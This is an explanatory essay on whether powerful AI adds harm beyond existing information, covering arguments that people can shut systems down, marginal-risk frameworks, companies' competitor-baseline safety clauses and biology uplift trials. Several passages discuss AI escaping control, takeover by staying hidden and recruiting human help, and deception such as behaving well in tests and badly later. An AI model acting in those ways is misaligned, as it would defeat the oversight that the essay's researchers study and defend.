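# Whether a powerful AI system could do harm beyond what its operators and existing information already allow

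## The question and the argument from dependence

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are computer programs that answer questions, write text and software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. They run on machines that people build, power and pay for, and much of their knowledge comes from text that people had already published. Both facts bear on whether a powerful AI system could do serious harm that would not have happened anyway, a question on which researchers, companies and governments disagree.

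The question is about marginal harm, which is the expected harm with an AI system minus the expected harm without it, all else equal. If a fraudster has a chatbot write a letter he could have written himself, he has done harm with AI, but the AI may have added nothing to that harm.

marginal harm = E[harm | with the system] − E[harm | without the system]

Here E stands for expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an invented example, a certain kind of attack would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, so the expected deaths are 10 a year. If a new AI system raises the chance to 2 in 1,000, the expected deaths rise to 20 a year. The marginal harm is then 10 expected deaths a year, even though nobody dies in nearly every year.

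Marginal harm can also be negative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of Google, which found possible security flaws in open-source software more effectively after building language models into its testing tools. Marginal harm also depends on whether the baseline for comparison is a world with no AI at all or one that lacks only the newest model.

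### What an AI system runs on

A chatbot is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Most current models are neural networks, which process numbers in layers. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell compares the layers to the floors of a tall building. The input enters at the bottom, each floor transforms the numbers and passes them up, and the top floor holds the result. To train a language model, developers feed it stretches of text with the last word missing, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the network so that its next guess is slightly better. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the resulting numbers are the model weights, which fit in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, and the file can be copied like any other.

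A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it onto servers, which are computers with specialised chips. Large models need many servers working together. A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. The operator is the company or person who runs the system and sets what it may do. Most users never handle the weights. They send a request over the internet, and the operator's servers compute an answer and send it back.

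An agent is a model set up to use tools over many steps, for example to run code. A program passes the model's output to the tool, returns the result to the model as new input, and repeats this until the task ends. An agent that books travel or repairs software therefore needs accounts, passwords and often a means of payment, as well as electricity.

People supply AI systems with chips, power, a network connection, money for computing time, accounts and repairs. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, pointed out in 2023 that few if any robots could mend overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion in 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith added that servers also depend on mines, refineries, chip factories and construction crews. An AI system that controlled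 all of that, along with the manufacture of robots, could do without people. Smith thinks this is possible in principle but still years away.

### Four premises

The argument from dependence is the claim that AI systems can add little harm because people supply, and can withdraw, everything they run on. Different writers have defended different parts of it. Put together, the parts make four premises:

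1. An AI system needs hardware that people run.
2. People can withdraw the hardware, or cut off access to the system.
3. The harmful information that a system could give out is public anyway.
4. A system acts in the world only through people, and through channels that people allow.

If all four hold, the system seems unable to do much marginal harm, because its knowledge adds little to what a library offers and it can act only with permission that someone can withdraw.

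*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an April 2023 post, argues against this position and counts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the writer Michael Shermer and Noah Smith among its defenders. It reduces their objection to "Just turn the computer off, bro", which is not quite fair to them.

In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), Smith goes through possible causes of human extinction, such as nuclear war, bioweapons and mass suicide, and looks for a way a large language model (LLM) could bring each one about. He grants that a chatbot could probably teach terrorists about weapons. But he reasons that if the method it gives is correct, the model must have learned it from the web, books or papers, where a determined search would also have found it. He therefore sees the model as a better search engine. It might make terrorists twice as fast, but Smith does not expect that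 to change the risk of extinction. His post is not about whether the added speed would matter for smaller attacks.

On persuasion, Smith argues that cults, despots and depression already lead people to do terrible things. If someone would release a bioweapon because a machine paid him to, Smith says, a human zealot will sooner or later offer him the money. Smith adds that a rogue chatbot would have to make mass destruction one of its very first requests, because any lesser outrage would put people on their guard.

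In *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, published in Skeptic in 2024, Shermer argues mainly that technologies improve step by step, so people would have time to see a dangerous motive emerging in a system and reprogram it. He borrows a list of conditions from the engineer Alan Winfield: people must build an AI equal to a human; it must come to understand how it works; it must use that understanding to make itself superintelligent; it must begin to consume resources, by accident or malice; and we must "fail to pull the plug". Because all of these conditions would have to be met, Winfield judges the risk improbable, though not impossible.

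In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the AI company Anthropic a letter placing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Sorting customers by nationality on a shared cloud service would have been awkward, and The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that the company instead switched both models off for everyone, three days after launching Fable 5. The episode is good evidence that an operator can cut off its own customers quickly, but it involved no system working against the shutdown and no copy outside the company's control.

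In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Peter Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, on how simple it is to shut down an AI system locally: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Proposals for a general emergency stop remain under debate.

The remaining claim is about people and channels. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* illustrates it with a villain who has a fiendish intellect but cannot perform any physical act without a mechanical aid or an accomplice, and so must bribe, blackmail and persuade. Lee makes the practical case in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023). Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a light-bulb filament, and Lee thinks most inventions need similar trial and error, with many helpers who will want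 to know what they are working on. Lee raised this objection with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* imagines an AI building tiny robots in secret. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could avoid much of the testing by choosing designs that tolerate uncertainty, like toy bricks that click together without measurement. The two disagree about how much of engineering can be done this way.

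In an exchange with readers, Lee also granted the machine a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers, and considered whether it could build an army. He argued that a large factory would need a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would ask to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would need ports and airports first, and someone would notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires. Lee admitted that a superintelligent system might think of something he had not.

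### The argument at its strongest

Some of the early claims now look wrong. Smith wrote in 2023 that language models only talk, and only when someone tells them to. Three years later he wrote that this was true of chatbots, which are a kind of interface, but not of the underlying technology. He reasoned that computer code is also a language, and that models had learned to write it as agents from start to finish. He still holds that AI will need human hands for years, but his greatest worry is now a human terrorist who uses AI to design viruses and to break into automated laboratories that could make them.

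A stronger version of the argument does not assume that AI is weak. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review in Understanding AI of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Lee takes the arrival of superhuman AI seriously and agrees that developers cannot design models that predictably follow human instructions. But he argues that a rogue AI would begin with "a massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies. He observes that the physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers of Bletchley Park were cleverer than the politicians they served, yet none of them ended up with significant political power, because their ideas were useless without the resources the politicians commanded. He also expects rival companies to have comparable models within months, so the contest to worry about would be between the best AI and "humans advised by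 the second-best AI", and he doubts that the best AI would be far enough ahead to win.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop the same idea more systematically. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and describe a causal chain from growing capability to growing power to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but want people to intervene between capability and power. Some of the ways to do this are established engineering practices, such as giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that halt operations past a set threshold. The way organisations adopt technology also offers protection, because a system has to work reliably on less consequential decisions before anyone trusts it with more consequential ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible"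 stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it control of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception, such as a system behaving well in tests and badly later, as an important engineering problem, and they expect AI to help detect it. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they present the future they describe as a median outcome, without claiming certainty.

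In this form, the argument is that an AI system, however capable, can do only as much harm as its power allows, that people hand over power gradually, after seeing results, and that they keep both the means to take it back and AI systems of their own. This is largely a claim about how companies, regulators and customers behave, and it hardly depends on whether people can switch the system off.

### Kinds and sizes of harm

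The four premises concern more than one danger. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally does with an AI system. A common example is phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords. Loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system that acts on its own, and it needs no ill-intentioned user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists loss of control under malfunctions, separately from malicious use. The claim that dangerous information is already public mainly answers fears of misuse, whereas the claim that people can switch the system off mainly answers fears of loss of control. A single event can involve both dangers, as when someone deliberately releases an agent and then cannot stop it.

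Harm also ranges in scale from local damage to catastrophe to extinction, in which everyone dies. Local damage is harm that the surrounding society can absorb, such as a theft, a breach of one company's computers or a fatal accident. A catastrophe causes death or breakdown on the scale of a country or the whole world, but leaves survivors who could rebuild.

A catastrophe could kill most people without causing extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer describes how his team at RAND tested whether AI could kill every human being. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not cause extinction either. But the team could not rule out some routes, including a combination of engineered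 pathogens and the secret manufacture of a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases.

Vermeer concludes that for any of these to succeed, an AI system would need four things: extinction as an objective, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden for long enough, and the ability to carry on after the humans who supported it were gone. The team set aside catastrophes short of extinction at the start, so its findings do not show how hard those would be to cause. A system that caused one would not necessarily have to carry on without human support.

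A premise can hold for one kind of harm and fail for another, even on the same machine. Suppose someone runs a model from downloaded weights on a home computer. If the owner is honest and the model, working as an agent, starts deleting files he wanted to keep, he can pull the plug and has every reason to do so. If he is a fraudster using the model to write phishing emails, he can still pull the plug, but he wants the emails to go out. The developer cannot recall the weights either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of a released model as spreading irreversibly, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. The police could still seize the computer if they knew where it was.

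## How added harm is measured

The question of marginal harm came up early in the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. By early 2024 some researchers were warning that such models would help people run scams, break into computers or build bioweapons. Others pointed out that much of the same help was already on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) thought the debate was so contentious partly because studies had examined different parts of the problem. They adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps for judging how much risk a model adds.

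### Six steps, applied to phishing

For example, a developer might be about to release the weights of a model that writes fluent emails, which could be used for spear phishing (phishing tailored to one victim).

1. Identify the threat. The analyst says who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone fraudster after an accountant's password is a different threat from a foreign intelligence service.
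2. Estimate the existing risk. Fraudsters already write these emails themselves, so the analyst needs to know how many they send and how much they steal without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services filter out suspicious messages, and many companies ask for a second proof of identity at login.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. This means asking what the model changes, given the answers to steps 2 and 3. Kapoor and colleagues observe that filters can catch spear-phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, and they count this as a worry that existing measures handle well.
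5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders also adapt, and they can use the same models, for example to build better detectors.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The answer might change if models became much cheaper to run, or if fraudsters adapted faster than expected.

The point about filters applies to each email, but the number that get through also depends on how many are sent. If a filter stops 99 emails in 100 and fraudsters send 1,000, ten get through. If a model lets them send 10,000, a hundred get through, although the filter works as well as before. So step 4 needs an estimate of volume as well as quality.

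Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing left out existing defences, evidence of added risk, and uncertainty. Four of the seven had no evidence of added risk, including the studies of bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. For biology, trials with an internet-only control group now supply some of the missing comparison. An incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but on its own it cannot show either that open models have made society less safe or that the added risk is small.

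The team also worked through two cases of its own and reached opposite conclusions. It judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first on systems they knew better, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. For fake sexual images of real people, it found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could train an open image model a little further to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use the result, and many such models ran on a phone or laptop.

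The first of these answers is now dated. It explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Astra is not an open model, so this does not directly overturn a finding about open models, but the 2024 analysis should be redone before anyone relies on its answer.

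Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot account for risks nobody has thought of or weigh a model's benefits against its risks. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take over, so the six steps are a tool for studying misuse and are hard to apply to loss of control. If an analyst takes a world without AI systems as the baseline, the existing risk in step 2 is zero because there is no system to lose control of, and all of the harm counts as added. If the baseline already includes several dangerous systems, the same analyst might call one more a small addition.

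### Two baselines

How much harm an AI system adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two kinds. A pre-AI baseline is fixed at a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it changes whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they referred to.

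"Pre-AI" is a loose name, since some capable chatbots already existed in 2023. Companies that fix a date also choose different ones, with OpenAI's falling before ChatGPT's release and Anthropic's after it. The test in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023.

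With a moving baseline, small additions can grow into a large one. In the invented example from the previous section, a certain kind of attack causes 10 expected deaths a year. Suppose that developers then release eight models, one after another, and that each adds 10% to the risk left by the last. After n releases the risk is

risk after n releases = starting risk × 1.1ⁿ

| Releases | Expected deaths a year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
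|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 11.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 12.1 | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 14.6 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 21.4 | 10% | 114% |

If eight successive releases each raise the risk by 10%, together they multiply it by about 2.14. Yet every developer that uses a post-AI baseline, which includes the earlier releases, can truthfully report an increase of 10%. A rule that blocked any release adding more than 15% would allow all eight. A developer could report an even smaller increase by splitting one release into two that each add about 4.9%. Even without compounding, eight releases that each added 10% of the original risk would raise it by 80%.

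The example assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders cut the risk by about 9% after each release, it would return to 10 expected deaths every time. So the arithmetic does not prove that real risk is growing, but a reader who saw only the eight reports of 10% could not tell whether the risk was growing or returning to the same level each time.

### What companies' policies allow

The most contentious post-AI baseline is a rival's model. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities require. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these documents for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and at least six referred, openly or by implication, to marginal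 risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a provision could let a company relax its safeguards when a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

The most explicit clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), under which the company may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) but was still applying the framework to Astra the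 next month.

Anthropic has changed its position more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. By May 2025, the policy said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026. The current version, in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds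 that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic's remaining firm commitments depend on the competition. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions. Neither commitment covers the situation where a careless rival is close behind, which is where an argument from marginal risk would matter most. If Anthropic relies partly on such an argument while risk across the industry is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term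 Benefit Trust, must both approve.

Both companies therefore use a fixed date when judging whether certain capabilities are dangerous, and consider their rivals when deciding how to respond.

The other four frameworks are vaguer. Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, allows weaker security for a model if its capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. The other three date from February 2025. Meta's treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Amazon's test is whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. Those tools might include other models. Microsoft's compares a model with the tools and information already available, including open models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this comparison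 makes Microsoft's assessment "contingent on other companies' risk tolerance".

### When matching a rival adds risk

The reasoning behind the clauses is plausible. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, blocking the same request on another may achieve little. But Williams and colleagues argue that before acting on this reasoning, a company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

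Companies have trouble measuring how much harm even their own models could add. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's safeguards is harder, because companies keep some of them confidential and outside testers may not notice them all. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to believe its rival is careless.

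The third condition depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three assumptions: bad actors know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. A fraudster who already pays for a well-known chatbot may never have heard of a more permissive one, or may not know how to run it. If the well-known chatbot drops its safeguards, he gets help he would not otherwise have found. Two models with different strengths can also do more together than either could alone.

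The existence of similar systems is an even weaker excuse for accidents. If two chatbots give dangerous medical advice, the second harms its own users in addition to those harmed by the first. Similarly, if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and a second has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double. Escaped systems could also interact and cause more harm.

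### Whether small additions justify themselves

Marginal assessment is still generally sensible, as Williams and colleagues themselves say. Without it, an analyst could test a chatbot on facts about dangerous pathogens, find that it answers correctly, and raise an alarm about information that anyone can find with a web search. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has good figures for their absolute probability, but researchers can compare what people accomplish with and without a model.

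They object to using competitors as the baseline because they think it could erode standards in two ways. In a race to the bottom, one careless company relaxes its safeguards and the rest quickly follow. In a slow decline, which they compare to a frog in gradually heating water, each company makes a change that looks negligible by itself, and nobody adds the changes up. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would limit the race but might not stop the slow decline, because one company could settle just above the worst, and the next just above that.

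Better measurement cannot solve a further problem, which is that every contributor's marginal harm can be zero even when together they cause a death. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to give him a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine, so each mine's marginal harm is zero. Some courts would hold all five owners liable. Meta's wording, read literally, allows the same defence. If either of two models could enable a catastrophe, the catastrophe would not depend on "this particular model" in either case.

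When other industries compare new systems with old ones, they usually do so to keep standards up. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI developers' shifting baselines with the stable ones that most mature safety-critical industries use.

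The developers reply that a fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies, describes them in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A company that held to a 2023 standard forever could fall behind less scrupulous rivals, and the standard would not account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. The Forum also concedes the main objection, which it calls "risk creep", and says that common practices across the industry would help.

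The reply is fair about what a single company can achieve, but it treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines its marginal analysis in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Any one developer may be unable to avoid those risks, but all the developers together, or a government that regulates them, could avoid them.

A developer can also measure against a fixed baseline without promising to act on it alone. In the invented example, the developer of the eighth model could report that its model had added 10% and that the total had risen by 114% since the start. The developer could use the first figure to estimate roughly what it could change by holding back, and a regulator could use the second to judge whether the industry as a whole had gone too far. Alaga and Chen similarly recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives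 the risk, and prepare to bring the total down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Anthropic's current policy requires its regular risk reports to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small. The 2023 policy was stricter about loosening restrictions because of rivals. Williams and colleagues note that it allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and only in consultation with government authorities.

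## Help with knowledge that is already public

If harmful information is already public, as the argument from dependence assumes, a chatbot is only the better search engine that Noah Smith described. Researchers can test this by giving one group of people the internet and another group the internet and AI, then setting both the same task. They call the AI group's advantage "uplift." The internet-only group represents what people could do before AI, so if AI only repeats what a patient searcher would find, uplift should be close to zero.

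Most of these trials are in biology, because AI companies and governments regard help with biological weapons as one of the most serious forms of misuse. The early results supported Smith. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, covers two trials from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people on planning a biological threat and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy slightly at most, by too little to distinguish from chance. RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans made with a language model and those made without one.

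The models in those trials are long out of date. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a model's exam score does not measure how much the model helps its users.

### Finding a fact and using it

Laboratory work, like driving, cannot be learned from a manual alone. It also depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up through practice and struggle to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A chatbot cannot give someone that practice, but it can suggest what went wrong when a user describes a failed attempt, which a library cannot do. It can also find the one relevant paper among thousands, some of them outdated or wrong.

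In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of help improves novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. They gave 57 biology novices eight groups of written and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the AI group could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

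AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure is that they became 4.16 times more accurate, but this is a ratio of odds, where

odds = p / (1 − p)

and p is the chance of a right answer. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. In plain terms, the novices with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often.

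On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and experts without it 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result does not show that the novices had gained a virologist's expertise. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared.

People with only the internet had ample time to search and still got about 95% of the answers wrong. Smith may be right that a determined search would have turned up much of what the novices needed, but public information is of little use to people who cannot find it or do not recognise it.

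One exception in the results supports this interpretation. On a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the AI group did no better than the control group (53% against 58%). They suspect that having the paper meant participants mainly had to read rather than search. If so, much of the AI's help on the other tasks came from finding and choosing sources. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and the models sometimes refused to help.

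Error correction seems to have mattered too. Access to AI raised the share of responses that showed a major correction by about 37 percentage points, although the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 67. Access had no significant effect on how much independent research people did. Only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, far fewer than chose explanations or looking things up.

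Novices using AI did not get all the help the models could give. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. Some of them presumably overruled good answers or did not ask the right questions. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since about 90% of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, ran the largest test of whether such gains carry over to physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier public trials of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer.

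Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus that does not cause disease. Staff set the goals and taught safety but gave no other guidance. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content. The graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

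The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. One more in the AI group would have made the two groups' success rates nearly equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

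They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 novices in 100 would succeed without AI, the best guess is that 28 would succeed with it. The interval runs from 15 to 52, so it includes no effect and even a small handicap. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

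Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell growing was statistically significant, at 80% against 63%. That comparison is weaker evidence, because excluding people who missed more sessions can upset the balance created by random assignment.

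Most specialists had expected AI to help novices more than it did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. They predicted that 12% of novices would finish the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. They also overestimated how well novices would do without AI.

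### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The obvious explanation for the disappointing result is tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn manual work best by watching it. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less confident that the models were helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

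But the models also made many mistakes that had nothing to do with the participants' manual skill. On a task that involved assembling DNA, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI users first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that incorrect advice was frequent, and that 2026 models gave correct recommendations where mid-2025 models had gone wrong. Better models can therefore remove this obstacle even if users don't become more skilful.

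Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills and that security specialists risk relying too heavily on people's inexperience. They base this on SecureBio scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. The Active Site trial offers some support. More than half of the novices who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

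That finding matters for marginal harm in two ways. If novices can learn the basics from videos, inexperience is a weaker barrier than many people assumed, but AI is also less responsible when someone overcomes it. In both groups, more than nine in ten people failed to complete the central tasks.

The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways, because participants had a laboratory and materials provided and could attempt most tasks separately instead of combining them into one working process. It was harder in other ways, because they could not ask anyone for help and worked only during the sessions.

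### Why gains on paper shrink at the bench

Both novice trials used leading models of mid-2025, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference between their results. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain it, because the two ranges barely overlap. Converted to the same scale, Zhang and colleagues' result is a gain of roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times, compared with Hong and colleagues' range of 0.74 to 2.62.

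The participants in the two studies differed somewhat. Most of Zhang and colleagues' novices had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and some had tested language models before. Active Site gave its participants four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a picture can be the easiest way to show that an experiment is going wrong. Even so, the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. Poor use of the models may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

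The most likely explanation is the type of task. Written questions are marked separately, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the others, whereas one serious mistake in a laboratory procedure can ruin every step that follows.

A trial that tested written protocols shows the same problem. Anthropic describes it in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model. PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons had 16 working hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve had the model without its usual safeguards, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working.

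Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than biologists with only the internet. Their protocols still contained 4.3 critical failures on average. The best had two, and none was complete. The model working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, so the averages give little sign that the biologists improved on what it could do by itself.

These groups were small, and the comparisons between models are noisy. Ten biologists who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 failures, while ten who used the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, which may explain some of the difference.

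A rough calculation shows how a large improvement on paper can have almost no effect on success. Suppose, unrealistically, that the 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent of one another. If a protocol has f failures on average, then

chance of no failures = (1 − f/18)¹⁸

| Average critical failures | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 15% |
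| 1.0 | 36% |

Cutting the average number of failures from 6.6 to 4.3 makes a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely, though still very unlikely. Cutting it from 4.3 to 1.8, the level that Anthropic treats as notable, raises the chance to about one in seven. These percentages are not forecasts, because real failures tend to cluster and people in a lab can notice a mistake and try again. But the pattern matters for anyone reassured by the Active Site trial, because models could improve for some time with little effect on how many novices finish, and then the effect could grow quickly.

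Even a flawless protocol would not be a virus. Anthropic notes that the work in question is difficult for experts too.

### Novices and experts

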